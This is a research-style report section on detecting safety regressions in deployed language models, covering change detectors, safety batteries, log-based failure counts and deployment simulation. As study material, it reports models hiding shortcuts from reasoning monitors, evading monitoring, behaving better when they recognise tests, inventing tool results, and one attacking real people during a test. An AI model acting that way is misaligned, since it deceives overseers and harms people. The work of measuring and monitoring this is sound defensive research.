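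On nine small models from TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, and its hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, about 30 times as much. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Log-probability tracking still did slightly better overall, so it is the better choice where the API allows it.

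A test with an AUC of 0.90 is not accurate enough for a single check to trigger an alarm. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, hourly checks would produce about 88 false alarms a year. In their live trial, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the mixture stayed close to normal for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. A monitor that follows this rule would report a change several days late.

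A search of 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, found at least one near-tie on 78% of the endpoints. Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints from an earlier list detected changes in eight of them over 23 days. In one case, according to the hosting company Together AI's public changelog, the company had redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

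Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but the period was short and the researchers chose cheap endpoints. Flagship models may change less often. They may also be harder to monitor, because B3IT requires access to the first token the model writes. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and would fail on any other model with hidden reasoning that can't be switched off.

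A simpler test works without log probabilities or near-ties. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so asking five such questions 50 times each was usually enough to tell 16 models apart, including closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers designed the test to catch resellers that substitute one model for another, and small updates would probably be harder to detect.

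| Method | What the API must allow | New answers per check | Approximate cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Ordinary text output | 250, of up to 50 tokens | 16 cents |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10, of one token | 0.02 cents |
| B3IT | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | 15, of one token | 0.03 cents |
| Picking from a list | Ordinary text output | 250, very short | 0.3 to 5 cents |

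The first three costs use GPT-4.1 prices, while the last is a range across four models.

### Testing whether safety has changed

A detector can flag an update that makes a model safer as readily as one that makes it more dangerous. Outsiders have to repeat a safety test to tell which kind it was.

An early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions, so the change was public. The researchers sent each version 100 questions that a chatbot should not answer directly and labelled the replies by hand. They then repeated the questions with a popular *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) that told the chatbot to play an amoral character.

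| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's improvement is far larger than chance normally produces. GPT-3.5's rise from two answers to eight is borderline statistically significant. With 100 questions and a starting rate of 2%, the test can reliably detect a rise only if the rate reaches about 12%.

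Some of the other changes were in format rather than ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the June version had only added text around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed that text, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the code had improved.

The critics also objected that a maths test on identifying prime numbers contained only primes. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the change looked like a collapse in ability. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. But they chose the composites at random, and many random composites are easy to recognise because they are even or end in 5. The critics had excluded such numbers from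 their own test.

A change in format can also distort the results of a safety test. GPT-4's average reply to the sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. A grader that rewarded explanations could have recorded this as a loss of safety, even though the model was answering fewer dangerous questions.

The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in ChatGPT-5 is a better example of an unannounced change, because both tests used the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. The first results came from the public benchmark SpiralBench, which was run in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 openings in early October, and GPT-5 graded both sets.

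In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion outweighed protective behaviour such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although human graders found that protective behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by only about 2.6 to 1. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a change in the grader or the testing software is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

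The update made ChatGPT-5 safer on this test, but the model's name didn't reveal the change and wouldn't have revealed an equally large decline in safety either. Kaplan points out that neither this study nor the 2023 one reports the smallest change it could have detected.

### Using a cheap detector to trigger the safety tests

The two kinds of test work well together because a cheap detector can run all the time and trigger the full safety battery when it raises an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking this way.

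The saving can be large. The operator in the earlier example needed about 31,000 probes per version to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 5.5%. At $40 per million output tokens and 500 tokens per answer, one run of this battery costs $620 before grading, and daily runs would cost about $226,000 a year. An hourly B3IT check at similar prices would cost around $10 a year. If it raised the alarm twice a year, running the battery each time would add $1,240.

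The detector also gives an approximate date for each change, so the tester can compare the battery's answers from before and after it without mixing versions. Running the battery twice a year instead of 365 times leaves far fewer chances for a false alarm about safety.

The tester also has to run the battery once at the start, to have stored answers to compare with after the first alarm.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar arrangement for regulators. If a model's general behaviour drifted beyond a set threshold, the company would have to update its documentation. If its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests changed significantly, the company would have to repeat the full evaluation. Their thresholds are only illustrations, so a regulator would still have to decide how large a change matters.

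### Alarms without regressions

Many changes that set off a detector have little to do with safety. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that sends 800 short requests every few hours and combines the results using a betting test. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed.

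A month earlier, nearly every check of Kimi K2 on another host, DeepInfra, had raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, had raised none. Running a full safety battery after every DeepInfra alarm would save nothing compared with running it on a fixed schedule. Miao and colleagues also found that changing settings such as the system prompt could trigger an alarm even when the underlying model was the same.

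A less sensitive detector would raise fewer of these alarms, but it could miss a large change in safety that accompanies a small change in general output. A more careful approach is to run a small battery after each alarm, then the full battery if the small one finds a problem or the change persists. The small battery can rule out only a large regression, so the full one should also run occasionally without an alarm. None of these studies measured how many of the detected changes affected safety, so nobody knows how often these follow-up tests would find a regression.

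### Regressions without alarms

A detector can also miss a change that makes a system more dangerous. Suppose a company accidentally switches off a filter that blocks requests about weapons. The model's reply to the letter "x" will be the same as before, because the filter never acted on it. A detector would miss a fault in the software that sends sensitive conversations to a more careful model for the same reason. A monitor can catch some of these failures by sending a few dangerous requests every day, though these would reveal only a large change.

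Faults that affect only some requests are also harder to detect. Suppose 16% of requests go to faulty servers, as in the Claude routing errors of 2025, and a prompt whose two likeliest answers split 50–50 on healthy servers always gets the same one of them on faulty servers. The overall split would move only to 58–42, and detecting that shift would take about 600 requests.

A detector that tests a model through its API may not be testing the product most people use. None of the seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both a chatbot and an API disclose which dated version the chatbot uses. API results can't simply be adjusted to fit the app, because the direction of the difference can vary. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, but ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better. To test the app, research assistants had to copy and paste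 20 turns of each conversation by hand, which would be impractical to repeat every hour.

A company or reseller that wanted to hide a change could recognise the detector's prompts and send them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught would damage a company's reputation more than the hidden update would. That seems plausible for a large developer, but less so for an anonymous reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller is honest, because the result covers only the answers tested.

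Contracts can also hinder outside testing. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the terms of six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language broad enough to cover benchmarking. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

Finally, a system can produce more unsafe answers without changing. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 directly answered 2% of the sensitive questions when Chen and colleagues asked them plainly and 100% when they added the jailbreak. If the share of dangerous requests that used this jailbreak had grown from 1% to 10%, the share of dangerous requests that got a direct answer would have risen from about 3% to about 12%. Neither a detector nor a fixed safety battery would have found a change, because the model would have been the same. Only records of what people were asking could have revealed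 the increase.

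## Estimating failure rates from records of real use

Records of real use contain the requests people make, in their real proportions. They also contain far more requests than a tester could write. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 unsafe answers per 100,000 takes about 235,000 answers from each version, and a popular chatbot can produce that many in a day.

The records can also reveal failures that nobody wrote a test for, which Rao and colleagues give as one reason to monitor deployed systems. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that the automated search would notice any new failure that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A failure that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 answers would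 occur about 20 times in 700,000, and almost never fewer than ten times. So if the assumption is right, GPT-5.4 had no new failure more common than that.

The only evidence for the assumption is one earlier case, in which the search found a fairly common failure. In a service that gives a million answers a day, a failure with a rate just under the limit would still happen about 28 times a day.

### From conversations to a count

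Companies use language models to read conversations because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them, and most users wouldn't want anyone to. *Clio* (2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. A language model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as its topic and language, leaving out personal details. A program then converts each topic description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.

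Another model writes a summary of each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, because a summary of a small group could identify someone. A further model scores each remaining summary from 1 (contains details such as names or locations) to 5 (entirely general). An analyst can then start from a broad heading such as writing assistance and work down to narrower ones.

Clio is good for finding out what people do with a model, but it is poorly suited to counting rare failures because it discards small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. A failure that affects 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000, so with that minimum Clio would discard the group. The group would reach 50 only if the sample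 had about 500,000 conversations and the failures were similar enough for Clio to group them together.

Counting failures requires a random sample and a fixed definition of each failure. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random, removed identifying information automatically, and had GPT-5 grade the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using a separate prompt for each. They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The table shows some of their results for the last two models.

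| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stating something that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 322 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 207 |
| Harassment | 56 | 63 |
| Encouraging unhealthy dependence on the model | 13 | 32 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5 | 4 |

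The changes in harassment and self-harm are small enough to be due to chance. The rises in invented tool results and unhealthy dependence are much too large to be due to chance, but they could have causes other than a less safe model.

Clerical mistakes can matter as much as statistical ones. The researchers first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of untrue statements as 74 instead of 268, which would have made the rise to 322 look more than fourfold.

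### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Some published figures describe the users rather than the model. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people showed signs of distress in their conversations with ChatGPT.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
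| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes indirect signs of suicidal thoughts.)

The share of users is larger because one message in a week is enough for a person to be counted. Neither column is a failure rate, since the model may have answered well. OpenAI also estimated that answers falling short of its standards in these areas had become 65% to 80% less common. But for real traffic it gave only this relative reduction, so readers can't work out how many people still received such an answer.

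These figures can't be reliably combined with the newer ones, because the two studies covered different months and different parts of ChatGPT's traffic. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 30 in 100,000 messages showed heightened attachment. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy dependence in 32 of 100,000 answers. Together these rates would suggest that the model failed about as often as users showed any sign of the problem, which is hard to believe. The two studies probably also defined the problem differently.

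OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these, because it was still refining its definitions and methods. Experts also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Clinicians who judged the same answers agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

### When false flags outnumber real failures

OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

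Suppose a model gives 10 unsafe answers per 100,000, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 safe answers. The grader will flag about 110 answers per 100,000, of which only 10 are unsafe. If the true failure rate doubles to 20 per 100,000, the flagged rate rises only from about 110 to 120. Detecting this rise takes about 1.8 million conversations in each period, compared with about 235,000 for a perfect grader. If the grader also misses a fifth of the unsafe answers, detecting the rise takes about 2.75 million.

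A simple formula corrects the estimate. Let *s* be the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0.001, so a flagged rate of 110 per 100,000 gives a true rate of 10 per 100,000. The correction removes the bias but not the noise, so the monitor still needs 1.8 million conversations per period.

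It also requires a precise value for *f* that stays the same over time. To know the false-flag rate to within 10 per 100,000, people would have to label about 380,000 safe answers. If *f* rises from 100 to 110 per 100,000, the flagged rate goes from 110 to 120, exactly as it would if the model's failure rate had doubled. An update to the grader or a new model that writes in a different style could easily cause a change that small.

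Checking the flagged answers a second time works much better. In two samples of 235,000 conversations each, the grader would flag about 540 answers in total. If reviewers read all of them and correctly reject the false flags, they will find about 24 real failures in the first sample and 47 in the second. A few days of reading would avoid the need to sample about three million extra conversations. The company needs either permission for people to read the flagged answers or a second, more careful model to check them.

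Reviewing flagged answers doesn't reveal the failures the grader missed. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, but the new failures are subtler and the share the grader catches falls from 90% to 45%. The number of confirmed failures then stays at 9 per 100,000. Labelling a random sample of unflagged answers would hardly help, because at the original rates only about one in 100,000 of them is unsafe. A monitor can insert known unsafe answers into the stream and measure how many the grader catches, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

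As with a test battery, the best protection against a changing grader is to rescore old answers with the new grader. This is harder with real conversations, because a company may have promised to delete them. It could keep the samples it has permission to keep, and run both graders side by side for a few weeks before retiring the old one.

### When the users change

The rate of unsafe answers can rise even if the model hasn't changed and every unsafe answer is counted correctly, because users may send more risky requests. Suppose 2% of requests are risky, and the model fails on 5% of those and 0.05% of all others. It then gives 149 unsafe answers per 100,000 requests. If risky requests grow to 3% of traffic, the figure rises by a third, to about 199. With about 110,000 requests in each period, a monitor would usually find this rise statistically significant, and a larger sample would only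 make it look more certain that the model had become less safe.

The monitor can correct for this by calculating the failure rate separately for risky and ordinary requests, then combining the two rates using each group's old share of requests. In the example, the corrected rate stays at 149. But the correction fails if the requests within a group become cleverer or blunter. Suppose half the risky requests are blunt and fail 1% of the time, and half are clever and fail 9% of the time. If the clever ones grow to 70% of the group, its failure rate rises from 5% to 6.6%, and the monitor would mistake that rise for a change in the model.

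A model's failure rate can depend as much on how people use the product as on what they ask. GPT-5.4's rate of invented tool results was three times GPT-5.2's. If GPT-5.4 also used tools three times as often, it was no more likely to invent a result each time it used one. Dividing the number of invented results by the number of answers that involved a tool would show whether tool use explains the difference.

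Williams and colleagues found that the failure rate for a typical category varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. For the categories that moved most, the change between models was larger than the variation within a deployment. A 20% rise between two models is therefore weak evidence of a regression, while a threefold rise is much stronger evidence.

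OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during a deployment, though, so some of the variation may reflect real changes in safety rather than changes in users. Chance probably explains some of it, since a week's sample is likely to contain only a few of the rarer failures. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4 because its record was too short. The dates may also affect the rise in unhealthy dependence, since the GPT-5.2 sample ran from mid-December to the end of January and included the holidays, while the GPT-5.4 sample covered two weeks in March.

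This variation limits what a before-and-after comparison can detect, no matter how many conversations the company has. Suppose an unchanged model's monthly failure rate has a standard deviation of 20% of its average because people ask for different things. The difference between two months then has a standard deviation of about 28%, and the minimum detectable regression is 2.8 times that, as before, or about 80%. Averaging four months on each side would lower this to about 40% if the monthly swings are independent, but by then the company may have replaced the model.

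### Conversations missing from the records

Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, the API, the coding product Codex and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. They therefore describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

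A regression in the excluded traffic would not appear in the results. Suppose the sample covers 70% of conversations, and the rate of unsafe answers in those conversations falls from 10 to 8 per 100,000 after an update. If the rate in the other 30% rises from 10 to 30, perhaps because the updated model handles attached files badly, the overall rate rises from 10 to 14.6. The company would report a 20% decrease in unsafe answers, although the overall rate had increased by 46%.

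The conversations missing from the records probably aren't typical. Someone who wants help with a crime has a good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to let their data be used. If a news story about privacy persuades more people to refuse, the sample changes even with the same users and the same model.

Grading one answer at a time also leaves out context. In a later post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI points out that signs of risk can be spread across several messages or buried in an ordinary conversation. A grader that labels only the last answer may miss a failure that developed over 50 turns, or one that can be recognized only by looking at a conversation from the week before.

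Removing identities protects users but makes failure rates harder to estimate. A hundred unsafe answers to a hundred people are stronger evidence of a general problem than a hundred unsafe answers to one persistent person. If a monitor deletes every account identifier before counting, these cases look the same. It could instead replace each identifier with a random code, count the people affected, and then delete the codes.

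Outsiders usually can't see the conversations. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, attribute this partly to privacy and partly to companies wanting to keep business information from competitors. They note that Britain's statistics office regularly receives anonymised payment data from card companies, so sharing sensitive records with a public body is possible. But they warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, which seems a good reason to share counts rather than transcripts.

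Outsiders without access to conversations have to rely on complaints and incident reports, which include only a small and changing share of failures. If 1% of unsafe answers lead to a complaint, detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations takes about 23.5 million conversations in each period instead of 235,000. If press coverage raises that share to 2%, complaints double without any change in the model. Some failures almost never produce complaints because the user wanted the unsafe answer, such as instructions for a weapon. Stein and Dunlop found in 2024 that companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary schemes, which were less comprehensive than the compulsory ones in other industries.

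### Safeguards that change the count

When a company finds a problem in its records, it usually tries to fix it, and the fix changes the records. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of a model's unsafe answers. If the model's own failure rate doubles from 100 to 200 per 100,000 conversations, the rate users see rises from 10 to 20, and detecting that increase takes 235,000 conversations per period. Detecting it from answers counted before filtering takes about 23,500. A company should keep both counts, because the count after filtering shows the harm to users and the count before filtering gives an earlier warning.

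Sending difficult conversations to another model has a similar effect. The earlier model gave 149 unsafe answers per 100,000, with 2% of its requests risky. If the company sends every risky request to a safer model, the first model's failure rate falls to 50 per 100,000, though the model itself has not improved. If the safer model fails on 1% of risky requests, the rate across both models is 69 per 100,000. Users are better off, but if the routing breaks, the first model will be just as unsafe as before.

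OpenAI made a change of this kind in 2025, when it began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimated that poor answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% over a period in which it introduced both an improved model and additional safeguards. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the product improved, but it doesn't show how much safer the model itself became.

### When the model stops mentioning what it does

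Many monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its answer, because the reasoning can reveal an intention that is not apparent in the answer. The failure count therefore depends on how openly the model reasons.

A Google training run shows how misleading such a count can be. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown a large improvement, at least partly because the model had stopped writing about its shortcuts.

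The developer could find the unmentioned shortcuts by checking the work directly, but a company studying real conversations may be unable to do that. In OpenAI's results, an untrue statement counts as made up only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is untrue. If a later model stopped writing down its doubts, the count would fall even if the model made up just as much. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip important steps in their reasoning or learn to hide their intentions.

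The same doubt applies to a recent figure from Google. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80% when Google's own teams used its new model Carbon for coding. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether the teams gave Carbon the same kinds of work as earlier models, and partly on the number of alerts. A fall from 10 to 2 is only slightly larger than chance would normally produce, while a fall from 1,000 to 200 is far larger than that.

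Some evidence suggests that the improvement is real. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors, which should make its models less likely to learn to hide such behaviour. Carbon also tried to cheat in only 0.4% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a fixed test, and never succeeded. But Mowshowitz reports that Argon, Carbon's predecessor, could often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it had a motive to, although this hurt its performance on hard tasks. The fall in alerts would be stronger evidence if Google had also checked a sample of completed work without looking at the reasoning.

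### When watching is enough, and when to assign versions at random

Operators can answer some questions and make some decisions without knowing why a count changed. A random sample with confirmed flags can give a good estimate of how many people received dangerous advice last month, at least for the traffic it covers. One confirmed case of serious help with a weapon is enough to start an investigation. If several kinds of failure triple on the day of an update, the operator should probably withdraw the update before looking for the cause.

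To detect a rise of 20% or 50%, the operator needs to compare the two versions on similar groups of users. An *A/B test* does this by randomly assigning each user to the old or the new version during the same weeks. A news story, a school holiday or a new jailbreak then affects both groups equally. If the same grader scores both groups, a change in its strictness also largely cancels out. The 80% limit in the earlier example no longer applies, and the company can detect smaller regressions by collecting more conversations.

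The groups don't have to be the same size. A company could keep 1% of users on the old version after an update. To detect a doubling from 10 to 20 unsafe answers per 100,000, it would need about 130,000 conversations from that small group and 13 million in total. A company with a widely used chatbot could do this for every update. Before relying on the result, the company can give both groups the same version and check that they show no difference, as in Kaplan's null test.

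Random assignment doesn't correct the grader's mistakes or recover excluded conversations. With one false flag per 1,000 safe answers, two equal groups still need about 1.8 million conversations each. If the new version's style affects the grader's decisions, the comparison will still be biased towards one group.

The company also has to allow for people who appear many times. If each user has 20 conversations, and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, the earlier formula for clusters gives a divisor of 2.9. With a perfect grader, the company would then need about 680,000 conversations instead of 235,000. Assigning versions separately for each conversation would reduce this problem, but it would mix the two versions' effects on anyone who uses the product regularly.

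An A/B test measures only the outcomes the company chose to count, and only while it runs. In 2025 a GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test of what users liked, even though it made the model excessively flattering. A two-week test would also miss an unhealthy dependence on the model that takes months to develop. Because both groups usually share the same filters and servers, a fault in these can make both versions less safe without causing a difference between them.

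Only the company can run such a test, and it has to give some real users a version that may be less safe.

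## Replaying real conversations when models recognise tests

Sending test prompts puts no users at risk, but the results are useful only if the model responds to the prompts as it would to real requests. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, makes this less likely and can even make a regression look like an improvement.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers only when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. At first it recognises half the test prompts and gives unsafe answers to 4% of the rest, so the tester measures a failure rate of 2%. An update makes the model less safe and better at recognising tests. It now recognises 90% of the test prompts and gives unsafe answers to 8% of the rest, so the measured rate falls to 0.8%. Real users, whose requests the model rarely mistakes for tests, get about twice as many unsafe answers as before.

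Running more probes would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 1,500 probes per version, the tester would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement.

Test recognition makes a regression harder to detect even when the recognition rate stays constant. If the model recognised 90% of the probes both before and after the update, the measured rate would rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. The tester would need about 5,800 probes per version to detect that rise, compared with about 550 for a model that never recognised a test.

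### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

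These figures show that the model can recognise a test when asked. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, they don't show that it noticed while answering. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning and got very different results. The table covers alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and cheating.

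| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the transcript a test when asked | at least 98.9% | 5.38% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

Newer models seem to think about tests more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, but testers can hardly assume it takes their probes for real requests.

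Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the model's awareness of being tested appears to have shaped one of its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether awareness made those choices safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the published failure rates for test awareness.

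### Whether recognising a test changes the answers

Many models behave much the same whether or not they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a *honeypot*, a task designed to elicit cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%. Using 32,000 runs on six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than mentions of a test in the model's reasoning. This is correlational work by one author, so it is weak evidence about causes. Kaplan's most test-like probes also showed no less change than the others, although he couldn't rule out an effect.

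But the same line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose the wording change that had looked most telling in earlier tests, so the exact figures could easily shift. Still, the contrast with Fable 5.1, which was tested the same way, is large enough to worry about. A monitor that compared the two models on an obvious test would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

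Other studies have found that awareness of being tested makes models look safer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspicion of fake content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Work by AISI and the company Goodfire, summarised by bharadwaj, found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

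Awareness can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models sometimes refuse harmful requests because they recognise a safety test, and sometimes comply because they think the task is hypothetical. In a more serious case, during an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

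Discarding every transcript that mentions a test would solve the problem only if models always wrote down their suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that a simple calculation on the internal activity of six open models could distinguish test prompts from real ones fairly well, though it may partly have picked up differences in topic, since the tests included school maths and the real prompts were ordinary chat. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal barely predicted which answers contained such a sign, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

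A better check is to copy peralice's experiment by running part of the battery with and without an announcement that it is a test. If the announcement sharply lowers the failure rate, the ordinary result probably understates how often the model fails in real use. If the announcement makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because either awareness doesn't affect the model's behaviour or the model had already recognised every probe.

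### How deployment simulation works

Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real transcripts from inside the company. OpenAI goes further and reuses the conversations themselves. Williams and colleagues call their form of replay *deployment simulation*, and it has five steps:

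1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and remove everything after it. What remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any important ones to the list.
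4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the search missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast was.

The last step is unusual and valuable because it lets the company check its forecast against real use. After forecasting 16 failures per 100,000 answers, for example, it can find out within weeks if that figure was badly mistaken. A conventional safety score can't be checked this way because it makes no prediction about real use.

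According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. On all three measures of awareness in the table above, the replayed rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. But GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, and a model better at detecting tests might identify a replay from its old dates or from earlier answers that the model would never have written. A monitor should therefore repeat the measurement for each new model.

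### Comparing versions already in use

Because the prefixes stay the same, replay can also show how much of a rise in unsafe answers comes from the model. Suppose users got 10 unsafe answers per 100,000 in January and 24 in June. The company replays January's prefixes through June's version and gets 15. The change in the model then accounts for about five of the 14 extra unsafe answers, and the change in what people ask accounts for about nine. (The split is approximate because the new version may do especially badly on the new requests.)

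Both versions answer the same prefixes, so the comparison is paired. If half of the old version's failures recur in the new one, detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 takes about 157,000 answers from each version, instead of 235,000 in an unpaired comparison. The saving is smaller than in the earlier examples because rare failures are harder to reproduce. At the prices used earlier, generating that many answers costs about $3,100 per version, not counting reading the prefixes and grading the answers.

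The company should replay the conversations through the old version too, even though its original answers are already recorded. Otherwise, any difference between the replay system and the real product will look like a change in the model. This is another reason to run the old version thoroughly before retiring it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the GPT-5 series, using the 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour described earlier. They made retrospective forecasts for the older models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, though they had improved the replay system after the model's release.

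They compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When a failure rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

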